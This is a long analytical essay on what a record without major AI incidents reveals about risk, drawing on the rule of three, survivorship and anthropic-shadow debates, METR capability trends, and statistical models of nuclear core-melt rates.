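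A good record with past products also gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method of development has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no idea how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, ten AI models released without a major incident would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh causes one. That is probably too high, because few people would have expected beforehand that half of all releases would cause a major incident. But the formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

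### Counting miles instead of years

The rule of three works equally well with exposure, such as miles driven, in place of time. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to cover that distance without a death to demonstrate the human rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do so.

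One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper bound, would take nearly nine billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

By early 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Cars as safe as human drivers would have had a 99% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, and cars ten times as dangerous would have had an 87% chance. A record without deaths was therefore almost worthless as evidence about the cars' fatality rate.

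Driverless fleets have travelled much further since then. By the same arithmetic, a fleet with 100 million miles and no deaths could still have a death rate of up to three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Cars only as safe as human drivers would travel that far without a death about a third of the time.

Less severe harm can be assessed sooner because it happens more often. Americans report about 77 road injuries for every 100 million miles, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. But a car that is unusually good at avoiding minor collisions could still be unusually bad at avoiding fatal ones.

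All of this arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Strigini defending the RAND argument as valid if neither the car nor the way people use it changes. But developers update the software constantly. Miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the update did no harm, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. They thought the only way to be confident from the record alone that a fix has worked is to run the system for a long time afterwards without seeing the fix cause a failure.

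This is a serious problem for AI because developers replace whole models within months. An observer could count quiet time only since the latest release, which would discard most of the record, or count all of it and assume that each model is about as safe as the last. A reasonable compromise is to give less weight to quiet time from older models, but how much less is an engineering judgment that the incident record can't settle.

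### How long before a calm counts as a change?

People also take a quiet spell as proof that the rate has dropped. For example, large wars between states have been rare since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. Political scientists have argued for decades over why. Some credit democracy, trade and alliances, while others think it may be luck.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that the lower rate of large wars since 1940 would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. Clauset (2019) explains the method in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. He used a record of 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and defined the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years,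 and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the years in which wars began and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one, so a halving of the rate for 64 years was ordinary.

A quiet period looks more unusual than it is if it was chosen after seeing the data. In a Poisson process with the same overall rate, a 64-year period fixed in advance has only about a 15% chance of containing five or fewer large wars, but the chance of finding such a period somewhere in 181 years is much higher. Someone who notices a calm in the AI record and then calculates how likely it was should discount the result for the same reason.

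The sizes of wars make the problem worse because they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most wars are small and a few are enormous, so long runs of small wars are normal. Under the unchanging model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. With so few large wars, Clauset's test has little power to detect a change, so his result doesn't rule out that the world has become safer. He says only that any change can't have been dramatic. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that a model with information about who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait.

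Clauset's choice of measure is also disputed. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel argue for dividing battle deaths by world population, which is the right measure of the risk that a random person dies in a war. Clauset objects that this treats a larger population in Canada as a reason to expect more deaths in a war in Yemen. He adds that population has grown so much that dividing by it will nearly always produce a decline. Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things.

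Evidence that a rate has fallen becomes statistically significant sooner if events stop completely than if they only become less frequent. If the earlier rate were known to be 0.2 major incidents a year, the rule of three would require 15 years without one, or three times the average gap, before the absence was significant evidence of a lower rate. But nobody has a reliable earlier rate for major AI incidents to compare with.

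### When the careless ones drop out

Pooling data from safe and unsafe systems can produce a falling hazard. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), the statistician Frank Proschan studied the times between failures of the air-conditioning units in a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When he pooled the aircraft, the hazard fell as the time since the last failure grew, as if the units improved with use. A constant hazard fitted each aircraft well on its own, but the rate differed between aircraft.

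Suppose 50 careful AI companies each have a constant hazard of 0.05 major incidents a year, and 50 careless ones each have a constant hazard of 0.5. At the start, the average hazard is 0.275. After five years, about 39 of the careful companies and four of the careless ones have still had no major incident. The average hazard among those 43 is 0.093 a year, although no company has become safer.

These numbers match those in the example of the observer who didn't know which of two rates was true, because the mathematics is identical. A long quiet spell makes it more likely that the company being observed is safe, just as it makes it more likely that the world has a low rate. In both cases, the hazard an outsider should assign falls as the quiet continues, while the true hazard of each possible company or world stays constant.

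Mixing doesn't make the industry as a whole safer. If the careless companies carry on as before after their incidents, the 100 companies together still produce 27.5 incidents a year. The total falls only if the incidents drive those companies out of business or make them more careful.

Differences between companies also complicate the search for duration dependence. A Weibull shape below 1, fitted to pooled data, may reflect only those differences. Pooling can also hide a rising hazard. If every company grew slightly more careless with each quiet year, a comparison across companies might still find that those with the longest quiet spells had the fewest incidents, because they were already the safest. A fair test would compare each company with its own past. The same problem may partly explain why the seismic gap forecasts failed, since some zones around the Pacific may have been quiet for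 decades because large earthquakes are rarer there.

Hazards can also fall because engineers fix what breaks. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, in which the team removed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures, it was 1,054. The system had become between three and four times as reliable, but total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures less often and are harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

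### When nobody would be left to notice

If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to record it. Every surviving observer therefore sees a past without such a disaster, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes historical records misleading about the risk of extinction.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of occurring in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

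PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. They call this ratio the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use this against a well-known argument by the physicists Hut and Rees, who reasoned that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, at higher energies than any collider will soon reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this record should not reassure us, because nobody would be around to observe it if the outcome had been different.

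Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that 1/11 is the frequency of eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. Risk analysts have the opposite problem. They know the frequency and want to find P, and humanity's survival is evidence about it. With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, the chance of life lasting through 20 such periods is about six in a million. With P at 1/11, it is 18%. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher value.

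Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. If eruptions happened in k out of n periods and none was fatal, the probability of that record is proportional to

P^k (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k.

The last factor does not contain P, so it does not affect the estimate of P. The rest of the expression is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin from k heads in n tosses. For a long record, the best estimate of P is close to the observed frequency, k/n. Ćirković and colleagues use essentially the same expression when they extend their model to a series of disasters.

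Thomas tests the intuition that survivors are in a special position by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill learns the history of Earth's eruptions and can use their frequency to estimate P. Jack knows the same history and also knows that he is Jack, but it is hard to see why that extra fact should be evidence about volcanoes.

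The argument for the shadow owes much of its appeal to an analogy with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish reveals nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas answers that this is true only because the size of the holes has nothing to do with the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. Humanity's long survival is similar because it depends on the risk we want to estimate.

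Thomas's arithmetic seems right. The step most open to challenge is an assumption about how people should reason when chance determines how many people ever exist. Philosophers still dispute it, and Thomas expects it to remain controversial.

That dispute doesn't matter for incidents that people survive. When Q is 1, the overconfidence parameter is also 1, so even Ćirković and colleagues' formula calls for no correction. An AI incident that killed a hundred people or caused a billion dollars of damage would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of such incidents is ordinary evidence. Its strength depends on the length of the record and the amount of exposure.

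A more familiar kind of survivorship bias could still distort the AI record. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If he had picked the ten when they were young and all had reached 100, it would have been strong evidence that the diet protects against heart attacks. Similarly, if major incidents tend to bankrupt AI companies, an analyst who studies only the companies still in business will undercount the industry's major incidents. The analyst can avoid this by starting with a list of companies from an earlier date and following all of them.

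The record is too short to offer much reassurance about extinction, even if Thomas is right. By the rule of three, ten years of powerful AI without human extinction would rule out only rates above 0.3 a year.

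## Theory: how growing capability and use change the hazard

The rule of three assumes that the hazard stayed the same throughout the quiet spell. For AI that is hard to believe, because the systems keep growing more capable and people keep using them more. Statisticians handle this by letting the rate of a Poisson process change with the calendar. Ahmad, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events*, set out the standard version and apply it to accidents on American oil pipelines. Events still arrive independently of one another, but the rate λ(t) depends on the date. The number of events between two dates follows a Poisson distribution whose mean, Λ, is the rate added up over the time between them:

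Λ = ∫ λ(u) du

P(no event between the two dates) = e^(−Λ).

These formulas do not depend on the date of the last event. Suppose the rate of major incidents is 0.2 a year today and doubles every year. The chance of at least one is then 25% in the first year, 44% in the second and 68% in the third. The chance rises because the rate grows, and these figures are the same whether the last incident happened yesterday or ten years ago.

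This differs from wear, which makes a brake pad more dangerous the longer it goes unreplaced, though the two are easy to confuse. Ahmad and colleagues describe a common form of the time-varying rate, the power law, that has the same formula as the Weibull hazard but measures time from a different starting point. In the Weibull model, t is the time since the last event, so with k = 2 the hazard drops to zero after an incident and climbs again. In the power-law process, t runs from a fixed date, and an incident does not change the hazard. Fitting a new brake pad resets the clock, but patching one flaw in an AI product and leaving the rest unchanged does little to reset it.

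When someone calls an AI disaster overdue, you can find out which of the two they mean by asking how worried they would be about next year if a disaster had happened last week. If they would be just as worried, they believe in a time-varying rate.

### Use, failures and safeguards

The formula λ = r × E still applies, but both the failure rate r and the exposure E can now change over time:

λ(t) = E(t) × r(t).

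If use grows eightfold while better safeguards halve r, the risk per use, the rate of major incidents rises fourfold, even though the product is twice as safe each time someone uses it. For the rate to stay level, safeguards must halve r each time use doubles.

Differences in accident counts can mostly reflect differences in exposure. Of the 2,789 accidents in the pipeline data, which cover January 2010 to September 2017, Texas had 1,004 and Oregon had four. Texas has far more pipeline, so its count, about 250 times Oregon's, does not imply a similar difference in carelessness.

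The failure rate r is also a product of factors. Suppose an AI agent starts to do something dangerous once in 100,000 hours, safeguards miss one such case in 50, and one missed case in 200 does major harm. Multiplying these gives one major incident per billion hours. If people run agents for 200 million hours a year, that makes 0.2 major incidents a year. Halving any factor halves the result, so a developer can offset growth in use by reducing whichever factor is easiest to reduce. But a new model can also make fewer dangerous errors while doing more damage with each.

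The multiplication gives the wrong result when agents affect one another. A thousand agents that can all exchange messages form about 500,000 pairs, and eight thousand form about 32 million. If incidents come from these exchanges, an eightfold rise in use could bring a 64-fold rise in incidents. In that case r, measured per agent, would rise with use even if no agent changed.

Figures from OpenAI show how growth in use can outweigh improvements in reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The failure rate therefore fell by 30%, from 77% to 54%. Between September and October, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62%. If failures grew in proportion to this spending at a given failure rate, one month's growth in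 use would more than offset seven months of improvement, leaving about 13% more failures (1.62 × 0.70 ≈ 1.13).

The comparison is rough, because researchers may have spent more on each task instead of running more tasks, and because nearly all failed tasks are harmless. But it shows why falling error rates are weak evidence of falling total risk.

### What a quiet record is worth when the hazard grows

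If the hazard has been growing, the early part of a quiet spell reveals little about today's hazard, because the chance of an incident was small then anyway. Suppose the hazard grows at a steady rate g per month and stands at λ₀ today. Then u months ago it was λ₀e^(−gu). Adding this up over the last L months gives

Λ = λ₀ × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g.

A constant hazard of λ₀ would have reached the same total in

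(1 − e^(−gL)) / g months.

This is the effective length of the quiet record, and it never exceeds 1/g, however large L becomes. If the hazard doubles every D months, g is 0.693/D and the limit is 1.44 × D months. With a doubling time of four months, an endless quiet past counts as only 5.8 quiet months at today's hazard.

The rule of three works as before, with the effective length in place of the real one.

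| Hazard doubles every | One quiet year counts as | Three quiet years count as | An endless quiet past counts as | 95% upper bound after an endless quiet past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.0 months | 5.8 months | 5.8 months | 6.2 a year |
| 7 months | 7.0 months | 9.8 months | 10.1 months | 3.6 a year |
| 24 months | 10.1 months | 22.4 months | 34.6 months | 1.0 a year |
| Never | 12 months | 36 months | No limit | Zero |

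With a four-month doubling time, the second and third quiet years together add less than a month of evidence. Even an indefinitely long record with no major incidents could not rule out a current rate of six a year. That is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, but anyone who believes it is lower needs a reason other than the absence of incidents.

An observer's estimate can even rise while the calm continues. Take the observer whose beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 5 years, so that she starts at 0.20 incidents a year. She now also knows that the rate doubles annually. After T quiet years, her estimate of the current rate is

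a e^(gT) / (b + (e^(gT) − 1)/g).

| Quiet years so far | Estimate from the doubling alone | Estimate that also counts the calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.40 | 0.64 |

Her estimate more than triples in five quiet years, although the lack of incidents has cut it to a tenth of what the doubling alone would imply. In the long run it settles at a × g, or 0.69 a year, where the evidence from each quiet month exactly offsets that month's growth in the hazard. An observer who began with an estimate of one incident a year (a = 1, b = 1) would approach the same 0.69 from above. Two people who agree about the growth and the record can therefore correctly revise their estimates in opposite directions during the same quiet spell.

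### METR's time horizons as a measure of growth

These formulas need a value for g. The best-known measure of how fast AI systems are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt each task and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task about six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

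METR first found that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. If the hazard also doubled every 89 days, even an infinitely long record without a major incident would be equivalent to only 4.2 months without one at the current hazard. That record would be consistent with a current rate as high as 8.5 major incidents a year.

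METR says its time horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026, because the best models could solve most of them. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

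The formula for the effective length of a quiet record uses the growth rate of the horizons but not their level, so an error in the level doesn't matter if it is the same for all models. The growth rate also seems to be estimated more reliably than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. It found that a systematic error of plausible size would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

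*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but performance on tasks that require judgment lags behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

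The growth rate may be rising. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. If such a speed-up cut the doubling time of the hazard from four months to two, the effective length of an endless quiet past would fall to about three months.

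### Hazards that run on a task's clock

Several researchers have fitted hazard rates to METR's data, but their results are not claims about disasters. They measure time from when an agent begins a task, in the minutes a human would need to make the same progress, so the rates don't depend on the date or the time since the last major incident.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

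S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour ones. The model also predicts that an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that tasks consist of many steps, any of which can sink the whole attempt, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

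OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the squaring rule. In October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 46%, so the rule predicts about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated 35%. For March, the rule predicts 5% on the longer tasks, and OpenAI estimated 13%. In both months, agents did better on the longer tasks than a constant hazard would predict.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton found the same pattern in METR's data. He fitted Weibull curves and got a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which would mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

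He may have conceded too much. He had pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a mix of easier and harder tasks could produce such curves even if the hazard within each task is constant, just as pooling did with Frank Proschan's Boeing jets.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem is general. A Weibull curve fitted across many tasks with a shape parameter below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, so more data of the same kind won't reveal which it is.

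Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant, passing a one-hour task twice in a row is exactly as hard as passing a two-hour task once. If the hazard falls, the two-hour task is easier, because its second hour is safer than its first. Zhao made this comparison with METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, the results for nine of ten models did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

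The comparison assumes that repeated runs fail independently and that a two-hour task behaves like a longer version of a one-hour task. METR never ran the same task at two lengths, so its data can't test the second assumption. Long tasks might be harder per minute for an AI, which would look like a rising hazard. The direction of any change in the hazard therefore seems unknown.

None of this can make a disaster overdue, because the hazard depends on how long the current task has run, not on the time since the last disaster. But the Weibull shape k does affect how an analyst should measure exposure. If developers double the length of the tasks they give agents, the cumulative hazard per task rises about 1.5-fold with k = 0.6, twofold with a constant hazard (k = 1) and 2.8-fold with k = 1.5. The average hazard per hour of work therefore falls by about a quarter, stays the same or rises by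 about 40%, respectively. An hour of agent work is a consistent unit of exposure only if the hazard is constant.

### Does the hazard grow as fast as capability?

Putting METR's doubling time into the formula for a quiet record assumes that the hazard of a major incident is proportional to the time horizon. Nobody has established this. A more general assumption is that the hazard grows as some power c of the horizon:

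λ ∝ (time horizon)^c.

With horizons doubling every four months, c = 1 gives the earlier limit of 5.8 months on how much evidence a quiet record can provide. If c is one half, the hazard doubles every eight months, the limit rises to 11.5 months and the upper bound falls to 3.1 incidents a year. If c is 2, the hazard doubles every two months and the bound rises to 12.5 a year. The uncertainty about c matters much more than the 10% uncertainty in METR's doubling time.

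For accidents, c could even be negative. On Ord's constant-hazard model, doubling the time horizon means halving the failure rate per minute of work. If people kept giving agents the same tasks, accidents would become rarer as the models improved. But people will probably give more capable agents longer tasks with less supervision, since that is the point of having them. If they double the length of the tasks whenever the horizon doubles, the failure rate per task stays the same, and each failure can do more damage because the agent has access to more.

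Misuse is different because the person wants the attack to succeed. A model that can complete more of an attack by itself is more useful to an attacker, so c is almost certainly positive. Its size depends on how many people were held back by lack of skill rather than by lack of motive or fear of prison.

The horizon may grow faster than the hazard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for the models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard proportional to the horizon would grow equally in both cases. More plausibly, the hazard follows what the models can do, in which case c was small while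 the horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 and has been larger since.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real systems dangerous. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Accidents, almost by definition, happen where mistakes do harm. The time horizons are still relevant to large real-world effects, because an attacker would value the skill at writing and debugging code that METR measures, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that they are almost no evidence about such effects. But he is right that a trend on tasks where mistakes matter little may not hold on tasks where they do serious harm.

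Real work inside AI companies gives mixed evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026, compares METR-style projections with data from OpenAI and Google. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 to 41 times shorter than projected. A constant gap would not matter here, for the same reason that errors in the level of the horizons don't. More importantly, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

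Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. The relevant trend depends on the type of incident. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs only an occasional success, so the trend at low success rates is the relevant one. Even rare failures matter to a company that lets an agent control an important system, so the 80% trend is more relevant there, though 80% is still far below the 99.9% the company would want.

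A direct test of proportionality would estimate c from failures. If time horizons grew eightfold in a year while serious failures per million agent-hours doubled, counted by the same standard throughout, c for the failure rate would be one third, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Growth in use would enter separately, through E(t). Totals of reported incidents alone aren't enough to estimate c, because the companies that run the agents haven't published the hours of use behind them. They could publish those hours together with counts of the cases in which their safeguards intervened.

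### When the systems could not yet do the harm

Some hazards can appear abruptly when AI systems gain a new capability. If an attack requires skills that no AI system had until four months ago, it could not have happened earlier, whatever attackers wanted. Only the last four months are then evidence about how often such attacks occur, even if AI systems have been in use for a decade. If there have been none in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of nine a year.

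Steady progress can produce a sudden threshold when a task has many steps. If an attack has 30 steps and the agent must succeed at every one, each with independent probability s, it completes the attack with probability s^30.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Between the first row and the third, the error rate per step falls by a factor of four, and the chance of completing the attack rises by a factor of about 170. An observer who counts only completed attacks would see almost none and then a great many, but one who counts how many steps the agents complete before failing would see the progress coming. With 80% success at each step, an agent completes four steps on average before its first failure, and with 90% it completes about nine. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes the rise in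 completed attacks more gradual, but a defender who notices the attempt can stop it, which makes the rise steeper again.

METR's runs suggest that thresholds of this kind are common for individual tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task were among those it always failed, thousands of failed attempts would show that GPT-5 couldn't do the task, but not how the next model would fare.

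Most records without a major incident mix old hazards with new ones, so it helps to count each hazard's record from when AI systems became able to cause it. A faulty diagnosis by a medical AI could have killed someone at any time in the past ten years. If none had, and use had stayed level, the upper bound on the rate of such deaths would be 0.3 a year. For an attack that became possible four months ago and has not yet happened, the bound would be nine a year. Combining the two into one record of "ten years without a disaster" would make the new hazard's record look thirty times longer than it is.

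### A hazard that rises and then falls

People respond to danger, so exponential growth can't fully describe the hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, makes an economic case that the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe should first rise with technology and then fall. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

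A simplified version of the argument fits in a few lines. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of its potential that society uses, with the rest given up for safety. Consumption is Ax, and the hazard is

δ ∝ A^α × x^β

so better technology raises the hazard and restraint lowers it. While society is poor, it uses everything (x = 1), and the hazard grows as A^α. Past some level of technology, restraint becomes worth its price. Society then chooses x so that the last bit of consumption is worth exactly the risk that comes with it. If the value of extra consumption falls as consumption^(−γ), and the value of survival stays fixed, this gives

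δ ∝ A^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)).

The hazard falls from then on if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, an eightfold advance in technology leads society to cut x to a quarter. Consumption still doubles, and the hazard halves. If survival becomes more valuable as people get richer, the hazard falls even faster.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that if the hazard depends on the level of technology, faster progress can reduce the total risk by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, the chance of escaping catastrophe is 37% if passing through those levels takes ten years and 61% if it takes five. This advantage can disappear if safety research takes a fixed number of years however fast the technology moves, because rapid progress then reaches each dangerous level with weaker safeguards.

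The weakest assumption in applying this model to AI is that society sets the level of safety. An AI company that holds back a product bears the whole cost in lost sales but gets only a small part of the benefit, because most of the people it protects are outside the company. Competing companies will therefore choose less restraint than is optimal in the model. The condition on β and α could also fail. With α = 2 and β = 1, restraint is too weak to offset the effect of growth, and the hazard keeps rising even when society chooses the best available level of restraint.

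The value of a quiet record depends heavily on which side of the peak we are on. If the hazard has been halving every year, it was higher in the past, so three quiet years count as ten at today's hazard. If it has been doubling every year, the same three years count as fifteen months. The upper bound on today's hazard is 0.3 major incidents a year in the first case and 2.4 in the second, and we can't tell from the quiet record alone which case applies.

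## Observation: accident rates in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

Nuclear power, commercial aviation and the Space Shuttle have each gone long periods without a major accident and then had a disaster. Unlike AI, all three have reliable records of how much they were used, so analysts have calculated accident rates and argued about them for decades. The nuclear debate is especially instructive because experts have drawn very different conclusions from the same few accidents.

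By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Counts of the core melts in that time range from three to eleven. In a core melt, the fuel overheats until it melts, and radioactive material may escape. The latest was at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, when an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the power needed to cool three reactors.

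### Four models of one nuclear record

In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) fitted four models to a list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, counting Fukushima's three reactors as one event. They asked how much that event should have changed the estimated rate.

The simplest model assumes that every reactor-year carries the same risk, whether in 1960 or 2011. Dividing the number of melts by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated rate of 6.67 × 10⁻⁴, or one melt in 1,500 reactor-years. Without Fukushima the estimate would have been 6.18 × 10⁻⁴, so the disaster raised it by only 8%. Fukushima increased the count from nine melts to ten, but another year of operation by 433 reactors partly offset this. With ten events the standard error is about 32%, much larger than the 8% change.

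The second model also has a constant rate but adds the gamma-distributed starting belief described earlier. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque took that belief from a 1990 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study of five American plants and expressed it as one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The starting belief lowers the final estimate by a third, to 4.39 × 10⁻⁴, but Fukushima still raises the estimate by 8%.

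Neither model allows reactors to get safer. The third does, by letting the rate change by a fixed percentage each year:

λ(t) = exp(β₀ + β₁t).

The best fit has β₁ = −0.115, so the rate falls by about 11% a year and halves every six years. The fitted decline is so steep because half of the ten melts had happened by 1969, when there were few reactors. On this model, the rate had fallen to one in 103,000 by 2010, which implies about one melt every 240 years across the world's reactors. Fukushima then raised the estimate to one in 31,000, which is 3.3 times the old one (a relative increase of 2.3).

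The fourth model gives recent years more weight than distant ones. It is called a Poisson exponentially weighted moving average, and its central step is

a(this year) = ω × a(last year) + melts this year

where a is the weighted count of melts and ω is a number between 0 and 1. At ω = 1 nothing fades, and old accidents count as much as new ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated ω at 0.814, so a melt loses about 19% of its weight each year. After ten years it counts as 0.13 of a melt, and by 2011 the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl counted as less than 0.01.

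Fukushima raised this model's estimate 44-fold, from 4.42 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.95 × 10⁻³ melts per reactor-year. The paper's abstract describes the increase as a factor of ten, and the slides for a 2013 talk in Paris, *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, describe it as "x 50 times", but the results in both documents imply 44. The increase is so large because there had been no melt since 1989, and by 2010 the model gave the earlier melts almost no weight. The new estimate, one melt in about 510 reactor-years, is close to the rate from counting one melt in a single year's operation of the world's 433 reactors.

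| Model | Estimated rate in 2010 | Estimated rate in 2011 | Increase | Chance of another melt within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% | 25% |
| Constant rate with starting belief | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% | 17% |
| Steady decline | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3-fold | 1.4% |
| Recent years weighted more | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44-fold | 57% |

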